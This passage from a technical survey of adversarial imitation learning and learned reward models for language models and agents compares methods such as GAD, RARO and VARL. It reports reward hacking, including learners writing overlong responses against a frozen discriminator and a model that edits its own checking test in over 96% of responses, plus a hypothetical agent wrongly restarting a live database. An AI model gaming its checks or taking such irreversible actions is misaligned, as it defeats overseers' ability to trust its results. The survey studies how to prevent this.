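| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO on the outcome | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
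| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, Wu and colleagues claim an improvement of 2.8 points over RLOO, but these averages differ by only 1.8. The larger figure probably comes from another table in the paper, which lists lower RLOO scores that average 30.7.

Even rePIRL's 1.8-point lead over RLOO depends heavily on AIME 2024, where RLOO solved one of 30 problems and rePIRL solved three, as many as the model had solved before training. That two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, which gives a steadier estimate, the lead was 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.2 for Qwen3-4B. The coding gains are larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points, but were measured with one answer per question.

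The gain also depends on the size of the reward model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the 3-billion-parameter learner averaged 31.8 on maths, about the same as with RLOO alone. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the 4-billion-parameter learner averaged 38.7, compared with 38.4 for RLOO. rePIRL takes 13.3 hours to train and RLOO takes 9, so a small reward model adds training time for almost no gain.

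Two further experiments come closer to testing the learned reward on its own. In the first, Wu and colleagues removed the outcome from the learner's reward while the reward model kept training. Qwen2.5-3B gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which puts it at 59.6%. It reached 62.4% with the full method and 63.6% with the outcome reward alone. Correct answers may still have indirectly influenced the run without the outcome reward, because the algorithm uses them to sort the learner's traces and the paper doesn't mention turning that off.

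For the second, they froze a trained reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH dataset without an outcome reward. The new model performed about as well as one trained using RLOO with the outcome reward. This tests whether the reward can be reused, and GAIL's discriminator would be expected to fail such a test because its reward becomes flat as the learner improves. However, the new learner started from the same base model as the old one. Wu and colleagues also had to add a penalty for wrongly formatted answers to prevent reward hacking, so the frozen reward was not safe to optimise on its own.

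### AIRL's theorem does not carry over to text

Jin and colleagues describe their PRM as theoretically invariant to the environment's dynamics, citing AIRL. AIRL's theorem guarantees recovery of the true reward, up to a constant, only under certain conditions, one being that the learned reward depends only on the state. For a robot, this condition prevents the reward from including a shaping term, which depends on two successive states.

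In text, the restriction has no such effect. The state is everything written so far, so removing the last token gives the previous state. Each state therefore reveals both the state before it and the action that led from one to the other. Let $s^-$ be the text $s$ without its last token, and let $\Phi$ be any potential that is zero for the bare question and for finished texts. Without discounting, take any state-only reward $g$ and define, for every text after the question,

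$$g'(s) = g(s) + \Phi(s) - \Phi(s^-)$$

This new reward also depends only on $s$. When it is added up over a complete response, the potentials cancel, so every response keeps the same total. A maximum entropy expert would behave identically under $g$ and $g'$, and no number of demonstrations could tell them apart. (With discounting, the last term is divided by $\gamma$.)

Consider a question that takes one step of working and then an answer. All three rewards in this table depend only on the text so far:

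| Text so far | Outcome only | $\Phi = 0.8$ after the correct step | $\Phi = -2$ after the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 0 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Correct step, right answer | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| *Total* | *1* | *1* | *1* |
| Wrong step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong step, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total* | *0* | *0* | *0* |

The reward in the last column penalises the correct step and makes up for it at the end, yet it explains the expert's behaviour just as well as the other two do. The construction needs a reward on the finished text to offset the potential, and tasks with a right answer have one. Meeting the theorem's other conditions doesn't help, because text fails the requirement that links connect all the states.

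This ambiguity is harmless in theory when the rewards are used to train another model on complete responses, because the totals agree and appending a token works the same way for every model. But a PRM is valuable for its individual step scores, and many uses of those scores don't preserve totals. AIRL-S, for example, scores a trace by its lowest step reward. With the last column's rewards, the correct response would score −2 and the wrong one 0, so the search would choose the wrong answer. Clipping the rewards or looking for their largest fall can cause similar errors.

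AIRL-S also lacks AIRL's separate potential function, so its single function $f$ has to represent both the reward and whatever the potential function would have captured. The ideal step reward derived earlier depends on the learner's chance of success, which contradicts Jin and colleagues' description of the reward as independent of the policy. The evidence that the reward transfers between models is experimental. On three maths benchmarks, with responses from four models, using this PRM to choose among 64 responses outperformed using two existing PRMs by an average of 2.4 and 1.4 points. Steps that help one model reach the right answer probably help others too.

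The same ambiguity affects an agent whose state is its full history of commands and replies, because each history contains the one before it.

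## 2025 and 2026: discriminators that judge whole responses

Many demonstrations contain only the finished product, such as a poem without its drafts or a corrected program without the programmer's reasoning. If the learner reasons before it answers, there are no expert steps to compare its reasoning with. Token scores also lost much of their value in R-AIRL, because GRPO gave every token in a trace the same advantage. Three methods from 2025 and 2026, GAD, RARO and VARL, instead give each complete response a single score.

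This makes imitation a one-step problem. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so expert and learner always act in the same state, and the learner can't collect extra reward just by taking more steps. The reward also doesn't have to be divided among steps. But the score is an outcome reward learned from demonstrations, not a process reward, so it doesn't show where a response went wrong.

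### Imitating a model from its text alone

A smaller model distilled from a larger one can use the larger model's token probabilities to correct its own responses, but companies often sell access only to the text a model generates. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handles this case with generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

GAD's discriminator is a copy of the learner with an extra output, a score $h(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. It trains with SPIN's loss, which pushes the score of the expert's response above the learner's for the same prompt.

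The learner's reward is $h(x,y)$, and GRPO compares eight responses to each prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score is

$$h^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $p_E$ is the expert's distribution and $\pi$ the distribution of the negatives. The constant $c(x)$ cancels when GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. What remains is the logit of GAIL's optimal discriminator, so the reward again measures the current gap between expert and learner.

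Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and had it answer 200,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. Each learner trained on these answers for one epoch of SFT, alongside the discriminator, and then had two epochs of adversarial training. GPT-4o scored the learners' answers against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. The last three columns show averages over three sets of prompts from other sources.

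| Learner | Chatbot prompts: before | SFT | GAD | Other prompts: before | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

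GAD beats SFT in every row, and human judges also preferred its responses in most comparisons. But GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, scored 51.7 and 49.8, less than the 14-billion-parameter learner imitating it. A perfect imitator would score the same as its teacher, so something other than imitation must explain the learner's higher scores. One possible explanation is length, since model judges may favour longer answers and the learner's responses to the chatbot prompts averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's.

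How the discriminator is trained also affects the learner's score. When the discriminator was not trained during the SFT epoch, the 7-billion-parameter learner scored 49.0 on the chatbot prompts, slightly below SFT. Training the discriminator to judge each response alone, with the usual classification loss, lowered the 3-billion-parameter learner's score from 48.9 to 47.9. A larger discriminator did not help.

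### A frozen discriminator and a retrained one

Ye and colleagues also directly tested on-policy negatives for language models. They trained a learner by SFT, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the learner was writing excessively long responses, up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training on the current learner's responses, the learner did not develop this problem at any point in the run.

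Response length may explain why frozen and retrained discriminators behave differently. After SFT, the Qwen learners' responses were slightly shorter than GPT-5-Chat's (320 tokens against 329, for the 7-billion-parameter learner). A discriminator trained on such responses may learn that longer is better. If it were then frozen, it would keep rewarding length even after the learner's responses became longer than the teacher's. A retrained discriminator can learn that very long responses now come from the learner, and score them lower.

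This is clear evidence that optimising against a saved discriminator for long is unsafe. The evidence that GAD avoids reward hacking is weaker. Its learners also ended up writing longer responses than their teacher, and Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints by GPT-4o score from those whose responses were of acceptable length. Retraining the discriminator evidently limited the drift towards longer responses but did not eliminate it.

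### Older negatives alongside new ones

The frozen discriminator experiment shows that new negatives are necessary. Ma and colleagues also tested whether old ones help by replacing half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 updates. The batch size and number of updates stayed the same, and the learner still trained only on its own new responses. The table gives scores averaged over four sets of prompts, with three training runs per method.

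| Learner | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD with older negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains are small but consistent. With the Qwen learner and the two Qwen judges, the older negatives improved results more than adversarial training had improved on SFT.

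An example from the paper shows how old negatives steady the reward. Suppose 80% of the expert's responses are of type A and the rest are of type B, while the latest learner produces A only 20% of the time. The best score for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If recent versions of the learner produced A half the time and supply half the negatives, the difference falls to 2.01. A still scores higher than B, but the reward depends less on any one version of the learner. As in DAC, old negatives also bias the reward. A history of only 16 updates should keep that bias small, because the learner changes little in that time. Ma and colleagues prove that older negatives make the reward more accurate, but their proof assumes that these negatives reduce the reward's noise by more than the bias they add.

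In one run of ordinary GAD, the discriminator picked the expert's response from a new pair 89% of the time on average. So the learner was still easy to recognise, even though judges scored such learners close to the expert.

How scores are converted into advantages also matters, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes this step as the key challenge for GAD. GRPO usually divides the scores by their spread within the group, so tiny differences between eight nearly equal responses produce advantages as large as big differences would. RARO and VARL both leave out this division.

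### RARO: a critic that works through the answers

GAD's discriminator scores a response immediately after reading it. This may be enough to judge tone or layout, but checking whether an integral equals $\pi$ takes some working. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), in which the discriminator, called a critic, writes out its reasoning before it decides.

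The demonstrations are questions with expert answers but no reasoning. The learner reasons and then answers. The critic gets the question and both final answers, without labels showing which is the expert's, and picks one or declares a tie. The rewards for the two mathematical tasks are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
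| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |

If both answers are $\pi$, the critic can only guess, which earns it 0.5 on average, so it does better by declaring a tie. The learner then always gets 0.6 for matching the expert, instead of a random 0 or 1.

Cai and colleagues derive the method from maximum likelihood. The probability of an expert answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could precede it, which is far too large to compute. They therefore optimise a reward $r$ instead, so that the best learner under $r$, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight $\beta$, makes the expert's answers probable. The gradient is

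$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\nabla r\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla r\right]\Big)$$

which has the same form as in maximum entropy IRL. If $r$ is the probability that the critic labels an answer as the expert's, following this gradient amounts to rewarding the critic for each correct label. The derivation covers a critic that judges one answer at a time. The paired comparison and the tie are practical additions.

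One language model plays both roles and trains on both with GRPO. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of all earlier learner answers. Cai and colleagues removed these features one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large set of varied mathematical problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for learner and critic | 39.4 |
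| No tie | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic doesn't write out its reasoning | 35.9 |
| No earlier answers | 35.4 |
| SFT, for comparison | 35.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Removing the earlier answers did the most damage. The learner cycled through a set of tricks that worked on the critic, returning to each once the critic could no longer detect it, much as the learner in the three-lane example alternates between lanes. Eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie and learning stopped. This differs from the failure of GAD's frozen discriminator, which lacked new negatives.

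### RARO against SFT and a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the learner combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 provided the expert solutions. DeepMath comes with correct answers. For poetry, the experts are published poets, and GPT-5 judges whether the learner's poem is better than theirs. The table gives accuracy or win rate in percent for Qwen2.5 models. The "other" column shows the better result from two other methods that also use neither a verifier nor reasoning written in advance: DPO with the expert's answer as the preferred one, and reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable.

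| Task | Size | Before training | SFT | Other | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
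| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO clearly beats SFT, but SFT is at a disadvantage on the mathematical tasks because the demonstrations contain only answers, which trains the model to answer without reasoning first. On Countdown, RARO needed about 512 tokens of reasoning to match SFT, and scored only 33.1% with 256. RARO's lead comes from learning to search through combinations and check them, which SFT can't teach from answers alone.

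The gap between RARO and verifier training is 3.3 points on Countdown and 6.7 to 9.6 on DeepMath. This is consistent with DeepMath answers being harder to check. Confirming that an expression equals 24 takes only arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem. After about 150 training steps, the critic labelled around 70% of comparisons as ties, although the 1.5-billion-parameter learner solved only 41% of the test problems. Many wrong answers must therefore have received the same 0.6 reward as right ones.

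The critic also remained useful after training. Using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter learner's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic had probably learned something about correctness, since a GAIL discriminator that only recognised the current learner should be of little use by then.

RARO took 15% to 32% longer per step than training with a verifier, and it needed more steps. On poetry, the rewards and the validation score oscillated, though the score rose overall.

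### VARL: correct answers that look human

A verifier can also leave out much of what people want. If a program only has to pass its tests, a learner asked to fix one bug may rewrite everything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with a discriminator in VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The reward for a response is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the verifier}] \times D\big(\phi(y),\, x\big)$$

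The *feature map* $\phi$ selects what the discriminator compares. For bug fixing, it removes the learner's reasoning, because the human fixes come without any. For stories, another language model summarises the plot, style and tone. When the discriminator was given the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the learner's stories fluctuated. The summaries hide such shortcuts, just as a restricted input would have hidden the irrelevant blocks from the robot discriminator.

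Damani and colleagues use only responses that pass the verifier as negatives. The discriminator's score has no effect on responses that fail, and including them would let the discriminator use obvious errors to distinguish the learner's responses from human ones. Half of the negatives are recent, and half are a random sample of all earlier passing responses. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the learner, they update it only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

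### Why the reward is D itself

GAIL and AIRL use a logarithm to turn $D$ into a reward. The table shows the reward a passing response would receive under four formulas. A failing response always receives 0.

| Formula | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, as in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 |
| $-\log(1-D)$, as in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9.95 |
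| $D$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With AIRL's formula, a correct response that looks like the learner's earns less than an incorrect one. The next two formulas avoid this but have no upper limit, so one response that the discriminator confidently labels as human can dominate an update. $D$ avoids both problems because it stays between 0 and 1.

The expected reward is the pass rate times the average of $D$ over passing responses. (Damani and colleagues print the second factor as an average over all responses, which is correct only if passing is unrelated to the features.) Let $p_E(z)$ and $p_\pi(z)$ be the frequencies of features $z$ in the demonstrations and in the learner's passing responses. With the best discriminator, the average is

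$$\sum_z p_\pi(z)\, D^*(z) = \frac12 - \frac14 \sum_z \frac{\big(p_E(z) - p_\pi(z)\big)^2}{p_E(z) + p_\pi(z)}$$

It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two sets of frequencies are equal. A passing response then gets 0.5 and a failing one gets 0, so being correct still increases the learner's reward after the style reward has become flat.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing data contains 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix. VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the verifier alone did. The model trained with VARL made edits close in size to the human ones, while the model trained only on the verifier rewrote whole programs despite an instruction not to.

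In one example, a program sorts a list in a way that leaves the variable empty and uses the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT model corrected the symbol but left the sorting error. The VARL model corrected both errors and changed little else. The model trained only on the verifier replaced the program with a different, incorrect calculation.

For stories, the "verifier" is a language model that decides whether the learner's story is better than a human's. A stronger model with different instructions did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, still far below the 50% that would mean equal quality. Training on the judge alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of that model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The mix of tones in VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human one. However, the discriminator's summaries also described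 tone and style, so VARL was trained directly on some of the qualities that the evaluation measured.

### A verifier that the learner can cheat

The third experiment uses another version of Countdown, in which the learner returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. The learner is told to leave the test unchanged, but the training reward comes from running whatever test it returns. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original test. With Qwen2.5-3B, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of its responses. With the verifier alone, it cheated in more than 96%, even when a penalty kept it close to its SFT version.

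Cheating increased briefly around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell to almost nothing. It probably fell because altered tests are easy to spot, and once cheating was common, the discriminator could use them to identify the learner's responses.

Multiplying the two rewards, rather than adding them, matters here. Suppose the discriminator gives cheating responses 0.02 and honest ones 0.5, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Adding the rewards gives cheating 1.02 and honesty an average of $0.5 + p$, so cheating scores higher until the learner can solve more than 52% of the puzzles. Multiplying them gives cheating 0.02 and honesty an average of $0.5p$, so honesty scores higher once the learner can solve more than 4%. In the experiment, adding the rewards did much worse than multiplying them on this task, but the choice made little difference on bug fixing.

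About 10% of the demonstrations also cheated, so an ideal discriminator should tolerate a similar rate of cheating from the learner. If only 1% of passing responses cheated, the best $D$ would be $0.10/(0.10+0.01) = 0.91$ for cheating and 0.48 for honest work, which would push cheating back up. Cheating may have stayed near 1% because of the older negatives, or because the expert's cheating looked different from the learner's. With worse demonstrations, or a form of cheating that doesn't show in the chosen features, the same method could reward cheating instead of removing it.

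### Can a discriminator teach correctness?

Damani and colleagues also trained the learner on $D$ alone. On bug fixing, it copied the small human edits but its accuracy did not improve. The demonstrations did contain information about correctness, because an ideal discriminator would classify every wrong fix as the learner's, even if the edit looked human. The trained discriminator evidently didn't learn to use that information. RARO, by contrast, came within a few points of verifier training on Countdown.

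The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. RARO's critic is given only the final answer, an expression or a number. These have very little style, so correctness is almost the only thing that can distinguish the expert's answer from the learner's. A program has many other features, such as the number of changed tokens, which is far easier to detect than whether the program will pass its tests. A program is also harder to check than a Countdown answer, because checking it means working out what it does on every kind of input rather than doing a few lines of arithmetic.

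DeepMath makes RARO's task easier in another way. Each problem has one correct answer, which appears as one of the critic's two options. When the learner's answer matches it, the critic can declare a tie without solving the problem. The reward then comes close to the answer-agreement labels in R-AIRL. RARO needs no program to check answers, but its mathematical demonstrations contain the same correct answers such a program would use. The Countdown demonstrations are also always correct, because Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve.

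Task differences are probably not the whole explanation, because both papers include a Countdown puzzle. Training on $D$ alone barely improved true accuracy on Damani and colleagues' version, even though its arithmetic is just as easy to check. Their discriminator classifies one response at a time without reasoning. RARO's critic reasons through both answers and is instructed to identify the *correct* one rather than the one the expert wrote. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning on DeepMath, its output was always a tie, and accuracy fell to about the level of SFT.

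RARO's results therefore seem to depend on a model that can already check answers and learns from the demonstrations to check them more reliably. Researchers could test this by using RARO's critic on the bug-fixing data and keeping the unit tests for evaluation only. If accuracy rose, Damani and colleagues' discriminator would have failed mainly because of its design. If the learner again copied only the small edits, the better explanation would be that programs are hard to check.

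## 2025 and 2026: using the learned reward on long agent tasks

A single score per response works when the learner writes one answer and stops. An agent that repairs software or fills in web forms acts for dozens of turns, and each command changes what it sees next, so step rewards become attractive again. They are also riskier on long tasks, because the learner has more chances to reach situations that the reward model was never trained on.

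### Large agents train on other signals

StepAgent and InversePRM used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on text games, question answering and simulated or recorded websites. No published work up to November 2026 appears to have trained a large web, computer-use or software agent on a reward that separates the expert's steps from the learner's.

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, mostly learn by filtered cloning. As *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes it, developers collect attempts from people, stronger models or the agent itself, then fine-tune the agent on the successful ones. Most process reward models for these agents only choose among candidate actions at run time, but *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses process rewards in training, scoring single actions and groups of actions that serve the same subgoal.

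For software agents, a repository's tests can check a repair. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) uses test results and extra guidance to raise a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a reward model that scores whole attempts, but its labels also come from tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) refines the test reward by having the agent's own model compare its attempts.

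The methods most similar to StepAgent use the comparison with the expert differently. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trains small agents on pairs of actions, one from the expert and one from the learner. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) first rewards a model for telling expert actions from model-written ones, then trains it to act.

The lack of large-scale results is only weak evidence against learning rewards by telling expert from learner behaviour. Teams with a working test suite have little reason to learn a reward from demonstrations, so perhaps few have tried.

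### The reward rose while success fell

Choudhury trained an ALFWorld agent against a PRM fitted to 10,000 rollouts. After 400 updates, the agent's success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score on validation data kept rising. The policy had over-optimised by moving towards actions that the PRM overrates. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose during training, so the ensemble did not reveal the problem. One likely reason is that every part came from similar rollouts, so all the PRMs lacked data on the same situations.

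This PRM learned from outcome rewards, so the run applies to demonstration-trained PRMs only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because InversePRM also trains its policy for hundreds of updates before refitting the PRM. The problem may be even harder to notice with InversePRM. An outcome-trained PRM predicts success, so an average score of 0.95 alongside a measured success rate of 70% would reveal the error. InversePRM's values aren't success rates, so they can't be checked this way.

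Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, found the same pattern on WebShop. Their reward model also learned from outcomes, by scoring each step so that an attempt's scores add up to its final reward. When a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained on these scores alone, its success rate rose and then fell, while the scores climbed steadily.

Their remedy, reward-swap policy optimisation (RSPO), uses the step scores only to find new attempts. A copy of the agent trains on the scores for three updates and then acts in the environment. The original agent trains only on outcome rewards. These replace the step scores on the copy's attempts, and the best of those attempts make up an eighth of the original agent's training data.

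Over three runs, RSPO raised GRPO's average success rate on WebShop from 65.1% to 70.6% for the small model and from 68.5% to 75.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. When the copy trained on outcomes instead of step scores, the small model reached 64.1%. The step scores therefore seem to have helped find useful attempts, although results varied by several points between runs. A developer who has only demonstrations can't use this remedy, because it requires a way to check outcomes.

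### Checks that do not rely on the reward

Choudhury leaves open how to detect over-optimisation without measuring success. For now, a developer has to set aside tasks, test the agent on them at intervals and keep the best checkpoint. If no program can judge the results, people can, because testing needs far fewer judgements than training. The set can't be very small, though, because a fall in the success rate from 82% to 70% is 2.3 standard errors on 134 games but only 1.4 on 50. The final figure should come from a separate set of tasks, because choosing the best checkpoint inflates its score on the first set.

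Another check is to freeze the reward and train a new learner on it. Wu and colleagues did this for mathematical reasoning, but apparently nobody has done it for an agent reward learned from demonstrations. The new learner should ideally start from a different model, with a learner trained on a constant reward as the control. If the new learner fails where the old one succeeded, the reward probably worked only because it kept changing with the old learner. In that case the reward isn't safe to reuse, though the old policy may still be good.

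Probing the discriminator directly takes less work. The peg-and-ball test by Sohm and colleagues showed that even their weak discriminator had learned a feature that the expert's own reward used. The same kind of test works on text. Rewriting the reasoning in an expert turn in the learner's style, while keeping the command, should hardly change the score. Restoring the original reasoning and replacing the command with a useless one should lower it. If the change of style has the larger effect, the discriminator's score is a poor measure of how good an action is.

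### When a correct login counts as a mistake

Xi and colleagues describe a web task in which an agent has to leave a page, log in and return before it can post a comment. Suppose the learner does this:

1. Open the discussion page.
2. Click "Reply" and get a notice that only members can post.
3. Open the login page.
4. Log in.
5. Return to the discussion.
6. Post the comment.

The expert's demonstration contains the same six steps, but a GAIL-style discriminator still trains on the learner's six steps as negative examples. Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled loss can correct for this, but only with a good estimate of the learner's success rate.

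If a program or a person can tell whether the comment appeared, it is better to sort the attempts by result. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do this for robots. Their discriminator compares steps from successful episodes with steps from failed ones, and the one-step reward is

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

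Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the frequencies of a step at a given point in successful and failed episodes. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If opening the login page is the third step in every successful episode and in a fifth of the failed ones, the logarithm is $\log 5 = 1.61$ before clipping, so the step now earns a reward regardless of who took it.

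The formula is AIRL's logit with different labels, and both sets of episodes grow as the learner practises. Tsao and colleagues prove that the extra term leaves the best policy unchanged if each action has only one possible result and the frequencies are exact counts. After any step from a successful episode, the agent can repeat the rest of that episode and succeed again. Steps from successful episodes never score below $-\beta$, and all other steps score exactly $-\beta$. An agent that permanently leaves the path of a successful episode and fails therefore gains nothing in step scores and loses the outcome reward.

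On a real website, the same click can have different results, and a neural network has to estimate the frequencies. The proof doesn't cover that case, so it doesn't rule out over-optimisation there.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the method reached success rates above 80% and learned faster than training on the outcome reward alone. It also did better than a version of GAIL that had the outcome reward but kept its initial positive examples throughout. With a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model, the method reached 90% success in about half as many steps as training on the outcome reward alone.

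An experiment by Tsao and colleagues tests the login problem almost directly. They put successful episodes among the negatives, and the robot learned more slowly as the share of these episodes grew. When the learner started with no successes and had 200 demonstrations, ordinary GAIL did as well as their method, as one would expect if there are few good steps to mislabel. They leave language models to future work.

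### Two ways to repair a program

Suppose a program crashes when a date field is empty, and the expert and learner repair it differently:

| Turn | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Search for the error message |
| 2 | Open the date parser | Write a short script that reproduces the crash |
| 3 | Handle empty dates | Open the date parser |
| 4 | Run the tests | Handle empty dates |
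| 5 | Submit | Run the script and the tests, then submit |

Many engineers would prefer the learner's approach, because the learner writes a script to confirm the cause before changing anything. But if no demonstration includes such a script, the ideal discriminator outputs 0 for writing one. Labelling attempts by their test results would also solve this problem.

When there are no tests, demonstrations from several people help. If a quarter of experts write a script in a given situation and the learner does so in half of its attempts, $D$ is $0.25/(0.25+0.5) = 0.33$. The script still scores lower than it should, but the penalty is finite.

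Another option is to hide the commands from the discriminator and show it only their effects, such as which files changed and whether the crash still occurs. The two repairs above would then look almost the same. VARL's feature map does something similar for single responses. However, someone has to choose which effects to show, and an agent could do damage that doesn't appear among them.

*UI-Mate* (2026) puts the relevant part of a demonstration in its computer-use agent's prompt, but does not compare the agent's steps with the demonstration. A verifier checks only the final state of the machine, so the agent is not penalised for reaching the right result through different steps. However, this again requires a verifier.

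### When a mistake takes down the database

An agent investigating failed payments might do the following:

1. Read the alert.
2. Find time-outs in the database log.
3. Conclude, wrongly, that the database has stopped working.
4. Restart it, which interrupts every order in progress.

A discriminator needs such mistakes as negatives, but on a live system the learner would have to make them for real. Even harmless rollouts take time. Running 10,000 ALFWorld rollouts at about 15 commands per game takes 150,000 commands. The same number of commands on a real website, at ten seconds each, would take about 17 days of continuous use.

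The best solution is a copy of the system in which mistakes do no harm. If there isn't one, the learner can write commands that nobody executes, as in StepAgent. That includes the restart among the negative examples, but it doesn't teach the agent what to do after a restart.

Past attempts can also take the place of new rollouts. Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, use stored traces of mixed quality, which a language-model judge can rank. With a method called T-REX, they fit a one-step reward whose total $R$ should be higher for the better trace in each pair:

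$$P(\tau_2 \text{ is better than } \tau_1) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_2)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

If the totals are 0.2 and 1.0, this probability is 69%. Yang and colleagues call the approach contrastive IRL. It compares better attempts with worse ones, so it needs neither an expert nor fresh negatives. The ranking constrains only the totals, so the reward can still give individual steps misleading scores.

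To learn from a small number of traces, Yang and colleagues first reduce each observation and each thought to one of a limited set of states and actions. They train policies on stored data, then use separate stored data to estimate which policies are worth testing live. The chosen policy then guides the language model, for example by adding suggested actions to its prompt.

They report consistent improvements for two agents that diagnose outages. But if no earlier agent tried a restart, the stored traces can't show what harm one would do. So a live agent should still need a person's approval for commands it can't undo.

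### An expert who copies forty invoices

Suppose the task is to add up forty invoices in an accounting program. The expert opens each invoice, copies the total into a spreadsheet and goes back, which takes 120 actions. The learner finds an export button, opens the exported file and adds up the column, which takes four actions. A discriminator trained on the expert's recordings gives the export a low score, and a learner that imitated the expert perfectly would never use the export button.

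If the result is easy to check, training can rely on the expert early and less so later. *ATOD* (2026) uses a schedule like this for distillation, because strong imitation can plateau near the teacher's level. The outcome reward also needs to favour speed, since both methods produce the right sum. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.96 after four actions and 0.30 after 120.

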